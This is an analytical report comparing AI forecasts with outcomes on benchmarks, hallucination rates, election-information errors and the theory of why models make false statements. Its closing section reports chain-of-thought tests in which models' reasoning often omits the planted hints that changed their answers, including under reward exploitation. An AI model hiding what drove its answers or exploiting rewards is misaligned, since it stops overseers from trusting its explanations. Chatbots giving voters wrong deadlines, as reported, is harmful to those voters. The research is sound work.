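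Nobody can score the AAAI answers this way, and agreeing afterwards on a date for "soon" would help only a little. Suppose everyone accepted the end of 2027, and no solution arrived by then. A respondent who disagreed that a solution was coming soon might have been a confident skeptic or almost undecided, with any probability below 50% in mind, so the penalty could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

### Tests that AI passed sooner than expected

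In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The tournament asked 172 questions about threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants made their forecasts between June and October, so they finished just before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

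Four of those concerned AI's performance on difficult tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

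| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so a low probability for something that happened isn't necessarily a mistake. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would occur (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). But the tests draw on overlapping skills, and a single surprise, such as faster progress in language models, could have produced all four results. If the outcomes were as strongly linked as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest figure in the column, which is still low enough to suggest that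 superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. The same calculations for the subject experts give about 1 in 500 and 8.6%, so the evidence that they underestimated progress is weaker.

The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

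MMLU and QuALITY are limited tests of factuality because a model taking either one picks from listed answers and cannot make up a court case or a birthday. A forecaster could therefore have badly underestimated MMLU scores and still been right about how often chatbots would make things up.

LEAP's experts also underestimated the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged GPT-5.2's score when it published the survey results.

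A reader's comment on the institute's post shows why the size of this miss is hard to interpret. The hard section had only 15 problems at the time, so each was worth nearly seven percentage points, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. When LEAP wrote the question, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI systems could already solve collectively.

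Other forecasts from the same period were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94%.

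Todd attributes part of the error to misreading small gains. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial next to one from 10% to 20%, but each roughly doubles the odds that a model solves a given problem. If the odds keep doubling at a steady pace, scores rise slowly at first and then quickly. Someone who extends the early trend in a straight line will predict scores that are far too low.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

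The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, the median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. AI Impacts eventually posted results from its larger 2024 ESPAI survey, which Todd cites. The median forecast from its more than 1,000 respondents was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

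On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below any point can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work himself but got an essential idea from Claude near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the checking software and its library of mathematics, endorsed the proof on November 21.

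It was the second such result in three months. In September, an OpenAI model had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid motion. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that the solution fits the problem as Clay wrote it but relies on a term that many experts leave out of the equations. Some mathematicians may therefore see it as a loophole.

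The forecast of 10% by 2027 will nevertheless almost certainly earn a good score because of how LEAP settles the question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes a solution, and Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

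The two-year wait for a proof from November 2026 can't end before November 2028, so the answer for 2027 should be "no". The median expert's penalty will then be 0.1², or 0.01. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's article, read Clay's rules and put the chance at 2%.

The answer for 2030 depends on whether someone publishes a qualifying account of one of the solutions by the end of 2028 and whether Clay accepts it promptly. Clay has so far recognized a solution to only one problem, the Poincaré conjecture, and made the award more than seven years after publication. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), Clay calls the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but stands by its unhurried evaluation, which requires human understanding as well as correctness.

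The panelists who gave low probabilities had different reasons. Many thought the two-year wait made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do, and they were right about 2027. Others thought that current AI systems could not do creative mathematics, or would need new architectures first. One expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems. Developments contradicted this view within about 15 months of the survey, but low forecasts based on it will get Brier scores as good as those based on the two-year wait.

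Panelists with high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who expected to solve one of the problems within 12 to 18 months. A rival company solved the Navier-Stokes problem 20 months after that statement. This roughly fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months.

### Forecasts that were about right or too high

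The AI Digest survey did much better on test scores than on OpenAI's danger ratings. Its 421 respondents, whom AI Digest found mainly through X and its newsletter, were not a typical group of experts. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had at most five years of it. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the best scores at the end of 2025 came close on most tests:

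| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the human experts' reference solutions.

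Respondents to AI Digest's survey had some advantages over participants in the 2022 tournament. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and AI Digest updated the starting scores a few weeks after the survey opened. By then OpenAI's o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which made a score of 40% much easier to foresee. Their belief in rapid progress seems to have mattered less, since Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

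Some forecasters have also expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development within a few years, made dozens of checkable predictions. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

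ESPAI's earliest respondents may also have been too hopeful. Grace and colleagues compared researchers' 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2022 and 2023. The predicted dates moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. The predicted dates for when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved later, but the date for AI researchers moved earlier. The later respondents had seen at least six more years of progress, but they could also be wrong, so the shift doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were too hopeful.

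The 2016 survey already included the tasks about answering factual questions. Vals AI's study of legal research comes close to testing the one about open-ended questions. AI products outscored lawyers in that study, so on a loose reading of "better than an expert", AI had succeeded in at least this part of one field by July 2025. The 2023 respondents had given the task even odds by 2028 at the latest. On a strict reading, AI had not succeeded, because the lawyers still did better on some types of question.

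### What expert judgment is worth

Grace and colleagues defend surveys of AI researchers because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, but they acknowledge that researchers are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. The 2022 tournament gives some support to both points. On the four AI tests, subject experts gave the actual outcomes more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, which suggests that knowing the field helped. But across questions on all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

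Groups were also more accurate than individuals. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical participant. To see why, suppose that each person's error has two parts: a bias b that everyone shares, and a personal error that varies independently from one person to the next with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is then

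b² + σ²/n

If forecasters share a bias of 10 points too low and their individual errors around it have a standard deviation of 20 points, one person's typical error is about 22 points (the square root of 100 + 400). For the average forecast of 475 people, the number who took the AAAI survey, the typical error is just over 10 points. Averaging nearly cancels the individual errors, but the shared bias remains however many people answer. A group's average forecast can therefore be more accurate than those of nearly all its members and still underestimate how fast AI will improve.

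The individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Even their median forecasts did not clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these methods had an advantage on many questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the current trend is probably a better starting point than an expert's forecast for predicting a chatbot's error rate next year.

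Experts are more useful where there is no trend, or where there is reason to expect the trend to change. For example, they can explain why better training might fix a model's spelling errors but not its errors about people's birthdays.

### From what AI can do to how dependably it does it

The record on difficult tests doesn't carry over directly to factuality. These forecasts concern the best available system's scores, and some of the most impressive results needed only one success. A model that finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and proof-checking software can discard the invalid ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects gets one answer and usually has no such software. The Riemann proof shows that experts underestimated what AI can achieve with a reliable checker, but it is much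 weaker evidence that they underestimated how often a chatbot's first answer is true.

Raza Habib made one of the clearest dated predictions about hallucination. Habib headed Humanloop, a London start-up that worked on language models, and had been a research intern at Google. Fortune reports that at a conference on April 16, 2024, he said he was optimistic that "we can solve it". When pressed on how long that would take, he answered, "Within a year."

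Habib's prediction did not come true. The AAAI report still described factuality as far from solved in March 2025, and OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April, gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions on SimpleQA. Habib may have meant only that researchers would know within a year how to solve the problem, which is harder to judge. The prediction also came without a probability, so it has no Brier score. The score would have been 0.81 if Habib was 90% sure and 0.36 if Habib was 60% sure.

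Habib's reasoning was better than his prediction. He pointed out that language models are surprisingly well calibrated after next-word training, and that later training on human preferences undoes this. He inferred that the knowledge was already there and developers only had to preserve it. But a calibrated model still makes false statements unless it also declines to answer when its confidence is low.

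Forecasters on Metaculus made a similar mistake when, for a time, they thought OpenAI would probably cut hallucination fivefold by June 2025. Both predictions were too optimistic, whereas most of the expert forecasts about difficult tests were too pessimistic. Two cases can't establish a pattern, particularly when one is an entrepreneur's headline-making remark, but they are consistent with what two academics said about the AAAI survey. Conitzer warned that researchers had failed to foresee how fast AI would change, and the test scores support him. Thickstun doubted that larger models would fix factuality in particular, and results from the first few years supported him.

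Forecasters have a different record on dependability at practical tasks, where they underestimated progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. A model's result depends on consistent success as well as peak ability. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, LEAP asked how long the tasks would be at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Todd reports that a model had reached three hours that same month.

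An 80% success rate still means failing one task in five. If failures occur at a constant rate per hour of work, a model that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about eight minutes (180 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.80 ≈ 8). That length would have to double four or five times to reach three hours.

Customers have not waited for hallucination to be solved. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be bringing in a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Habib had foreseen this part when he told the conference that AI could be useful without a solution to hallucination, because designers already build products that tolerate errors, such as search engines that list links instead of giving a single answer.

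## Factual errors since the surveys: measurements and mathematical limits

The AAAI report cited results on the SimpleQA test to support its view that factuality was far from solved. In December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the test's questions correctly. The report credits SimpleQA to Google, but OpenAI created it, as Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues confirm in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025).

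By late 2026, the best models could answer most hard factual questions from memory, but they had improved much less evenly at declining questions they would get wrong.

### Answers from memory

SimpleQA is a test of obscure facts with one short answer, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Models normally take it without web search, so it measures what they retained from training. Haas and colleagues found that some of the listed answers were wrong and that 119 of the 4,326 questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They cut the test to 1,000 questions, corrected answers and allowed a margin of error for many numerical answers. They also removed questions that all the leading models got right, so average scores stayed about the same.

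Their results from September 2025 show why accuracy alone can mislead:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 16% | 65% |

GPT-5 gave far more right answers than Claude Opus 4, and also far more wrong ones, because Claude often declined to answer. When they did answer, both models were right 54% of the time.

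With web search and other tools, models got nearly everything on the test right. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend it only for testing memory.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four Google tests of factuality. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had the best average, but it had not improved on its predecessor in every respect:

| What the test measures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
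|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 63% | 76% |
| Answering with a search tool | 64% | 84% |
| Keeping to a supplied document | 74% | 69% |
| Answering questions about an image | 47% | 46% |
| Average | 62% | 69% |

The newer model scored higher on recalling facts and on searching, but its score for staying faithful to provided documents fell by five points. That drop is larger than the margin of error, which is about two points for each score. A hospital that wants summaries of patient records would care more about the drop than about the higher average.

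The image scores are harder to trust. An AI judge decides whether each answer passes, which requires including the essential facts and contradicting none of the known ones. When the judge reported a contradiction, human raters agreed only 63% of the time. The judge also missed about a fifth of the contradictions that people found.

### Wrong answers when a model could have declined

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed its AA-Omniscience test to discourage guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, all hard enough that only a specialist should know the answer. Models get no tools, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than answering wrongly. An AI grader then counts the correct answers (c), partly correct answers (p), incorrect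 answers (i) and abstentions (a). Three measures follow:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model got right. If a model gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 100%, although only a tenth of its answers are false. A model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and abstains on another 81 has a rate of 10%, even though nearly half of the answers it gives are false.

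The table combines current results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with earlier figures from Jackson and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Most of the wrong-answer shares are calculated from the accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate, so some may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

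| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
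| Gemini 4 Carbon | at least 45% | about 2% or less | up to 53% | 4% |

The first four rows date from November 2025 and the last two from late 2026. The table probably understates recent progress, because the last two rows come from a harder version of the test, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the progress, since 86 models scored almost the same on published questions as on secret ones.

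Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader, but gave about as many wrong answers. Nearly all of its gain came from questions that Grok 4 had declined or answered only partly. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to only 22%.

Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that was still unreleased in November 2026, declined to answer far more readily. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that its 4.2% rate was the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If Carbon got exactly 45% right, it answered about 2.3% of all the questions wrongly (4.2% of the remaining 55%), so roughly 5% of the answers it gave were false. About 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were false, but Fable probably gave many more right answers than Carbon.

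The 45% cutoff matters because a model can lower its hallucination rate by declining almost everything. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B. Rates also vary widely among larger models. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) quoted 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, both from Chinese developers.

Models also make mistakes on easy questions. On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeatedly asks easy questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models each got between 99.3% and 100% of the question families right at least once. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4% right every time. A small error rate can produce such a gap. If a model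 answered each family ten times and its errors were independent, it would need about 99.2% accuracy per answer to get 92.4% of the families right every time.

### Errors in ordinary use

Voters need rules and dates that change between elections, whereas most test questions have a fixed answer. Before the US midterms of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers asked common voter questions about 63 House, Senate and governor's races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that the test produced 151,872 answers, with significant gaps between those in English and Spanish.

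Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. It also found that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

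The 13.9% rate is an average across seven services, and few voters would have faced exactly that risk. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven services gave the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

An NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. The interface could have affected the exact error rate, but given the nonprofit's check, it probably doesn't explain most of Claude's errors. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

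A separate test by the Washington Post suggests that unreliable websites are one cause. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) requested guides from six chatbots for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that the chatbots cited, some of which also appeared to be AI-generated. Models with tools can get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified because the web has reliable pages about the facts it tests, but a search about voting can turn up last year's deadline or a made-up list of candidates.

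In medicine, an AI answer that contains no false statement may still mislead a doctor who relies on it if it leaves something out. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale School of Medicine study from May 2026 in which first-year students revised their own clinical notes using AI drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, but the drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted.

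Axios also raises the worry that people will stop checking answers as errors become rarer. This could cancel out much of the progress. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and users check 90% of its answers, they accept a wrong answer 1% of the time, assuming checks catch every error. If the error rate falls to 4% but users check only half the answers, they accept a wrong one 2% of the time.

### Why training on true text can produce false statements

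In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) explain part of the problem mathematically. They imagine training text with no errors and consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. Their example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

No training text includes every such fact. Kalai and Vempala estimate how many are missing by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear only once, about 20% of those in the next batch of text will probably be new.

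A model that predicts text well should give about 20% of its probability to facts of this kind that it hasn't seen, because real text will contain them. This is roughly what Kalai and Vempala mean by a calibrated model, one whose statements generated with a given probability appear about that often in real text. This differs from the ordinary sense of calibration, in which a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

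However, the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. There are countless sandwiches, restaurants and days to combine, and almost every combination is false. When the model generates text, nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. In the simplest version of the theorem, which assumes that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

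hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the share of training facts that appear only once, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. With 100 million documents and a million plausible falsehoods for every true fact, the last two terms add up to 0.1%. If M is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate at least 19.9% of the time when generating statements of this kind.

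The formula is not useful for birthdays because each person has only 364 wrong dates for one right one, which makes the third term alone 300/364, or 82%. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove a stronger result in which that term shrinks to 2/364, about half a percentage point. They also extend the argument to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know".

They do this by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues test this sorter on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. They prove that

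generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

where V/E is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration. When both are small, a model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly must make errors in about 20% of what it generates. The bound is therefore low for spelling, whose patterns a sorter can learn, and high for birthdays, which have none.

### Why later training doesn't remove them

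These results apply to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Later training could teach them to decline to answer when unsure, but right-or-wrong grading discourages that. Kalai and colleagues found such grading in nine of the ten popular tests they examined.

The penalty for wrong answers that they propose can be set for any confidence threshold t. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, a model that answers with probability p of being right earns an average of

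p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points. The 2025 paper mistakenly lists 2 points, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67%.

To see what the penalty changes, take a model facing 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. It can answer everything, or decline the 40 doubtful ones:

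| | Answers everything | Declines the doubtful 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 69 | 57 |
| Wrong answers | 31 | 3 |
| Score with no penalty | 69 | 57 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | 38 | 54 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −24 | 48 |

With no penalty for false statements, the model that makes ten times as many of them scores 12 points higher. A company that used this score to choose between the two would release the less factual model.

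AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so a model gets its best net score by answering whenever its confidence exceeds 50%. That threshold is low for medical or legal advice. The scoring rule may also help explain why Claude Fable 5.2 can lead on net score with a hallucination rate above 50%, since its wrong answers may include many for which fairly high confidence was justified.

### What the theorems don't rule out

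Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and according to the 2025 paper, it is inevitable only for base models. Further training can make a model decline to answer, though this makes it worse at predicting text. A model can also look up facts in a database while it writes.

The theorems also give no statistical reason for models to make errors in arithmetic, where they can learn the rule, or on facts that appear repeatedly in their training data. Kalai and Vempala give the example of book and article titles, which usually appear in many places because their authors want people to find them. Many court rulings should also appear in many places. Invented citations, the best-documented kind of hallucination, may therefore be among the easier kinds to eliminate.

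*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact narrowly, as a statement that belongs to the body of text the training sample came from. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true.

Kalai and colleagues note that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a confident answer when a search finds nothing conclusive. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

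### Can models recognize their own errors?

Abstention works well only if a model declines mostly the questions it would get wrong. In the position paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), of Google Research and Tel Aviv University, doubt that models can do this well enough. They argue that progress on factual questions has come mostly from storing more facts, and much less from telling known facts apart from unknown ones.

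A calibrated model's confidence may not help identify which of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in earlier studies of factual questions.

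In their simulation, a model that answers everything gets 75 questions right and 25 wrong, and its developer wants to reduce the wrong answers to 5 by making it decline when its confidence is low. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model must also withhold 39 of its 75 right answers, and few companies would sell an assistant that withheld half of its correct answers. At 0.85 it withholds about 21, and the number falls below 4 only at about 0.95.

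Anthropic's results on AA-Omniscience fit this argument. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2, accuracy rose from 36% to 79%, but the hallucination rate also rose, from about 49% to about 57%. Wrong answers still fell from 31% to 12% of all questions because Fable had far fewer gaps in its knowledge, though it gave false answers at least as often where it had gaps. The newer version of the test is harder, so the comparison is rough.

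Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon, whose results came out six months after the position paper, may be a counterexample. That depends on how many questions Carbon would get right if it had to answer all of them, which the test doesn't measure. A rough calculation, assuming that its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, gives the AUROC it would need to answer 45% of questions correctly and only about 2% incorrectly. If Carbon would get 80% right when answering everything, it needs an AUROC of at least 0.83, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues found. If it would get only 60% right, it needs at least 0.94, far better than the earlier studies reported.

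The strongest case for optimism holds even if Carbon is not exceptional. In about a year, the share of AA-Omniscience questions answered wrongly fell from 49% for GPT-5 to 12% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a harder version of the test. If models keep learning more facts, that share can keep falling even if they get no better at detecting gaps in their knowledge. Search can supply many of the facts they haven't memorized.

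Models may also have stored more facts than they can currently produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests this by asking ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, to separate the facts a model has stored from those it can recall.

It concludes that the main bottleneck is recall rather than storage, so developers may be able to reduce errors without teaching models anything new. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) is also somewhat encouraging. It had models from three families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample claim by claim. The models failed mainly by saying nothing rather than by making errors.

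Incentives are changing too. Kalai and colleagues wanted established tests to penalize guesses. AA-Omniscience does this, but it is a separate test. Courts may add pressure. Voss reports that in May 2026 a Munich court treated false statements in Google's AI Overviews as the company's own and held it directly liable for them.

I don't think either side's evidence settles whether errors can be eliminated, but the optimists have the better case that errors will become much rarer.

 

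Yona and colleagues propose making the remaining errors less harmful by having a model state its doubt when it answers a question it isn't sure about. The stated doubt should reflect how likely the model is to give a different answer if asked again. Doctors earn trust in a similar way, by distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a guess. A hedged wrong answer would still be a failure of factuality, but not a hallucination, because the model wouldn't be presenting it as fact. The method can't catch errors that a model repeats with full confidence, and Yona and colleagues say current models are poor at expressing doubt accurately.

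### Which meanings of "solved" have been met

If "solved" means no errors, AI systems have not met that standard on any of these tests. On Humanity's First Exam, even the best model failed at least once in about one in thirteen families of easy questions.

If "solved" means making fewer errors than a competent person, whether the problem is solved depends on the task. No one is a specialist in all 42 AA-Omniscience topics, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 79% is almost certainly higher than any individual could get from memory. But a sensible person would decline most of the questions and might make fewer false statements. On voting deadlines, a local election official should be much more accurate than a chatbot that is wrong one time in three.

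If "solved" means that errors are rare enough for a given use, some uses already qualify. Someone who looks up a stable, well-documented fact with web search will usually get a correct answer, and can open the source if the answer matters. The risk is still too high for a voter who asks for a registration deadline and doesn't check it, because a wrong date can keep that person from voting.

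## Trustworthiness since the surveys: truthful explanations and dependable conduct

A chatbot could give every voter the right deadline and still misdescribe how it chose its answers. ESPAI's question about "true reasons" concerns this kind of failure, and most respondents saw less than a 40% chance that users will be able to learn those reasons in 2028. Researchers can now test explanations in several ways, and the results so far mostly support these doubts, although newer models do better on some tests.

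### Testing explanations with planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning truthfully describes how a model decided, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a truthful chain of thought should mention the hint.

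Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers helped a little, then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

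Young repeated the test on 12 models from nine families, all with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, about a third of the time, with the five kinds of hint that add text to the question. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not clearly higher for larger models.

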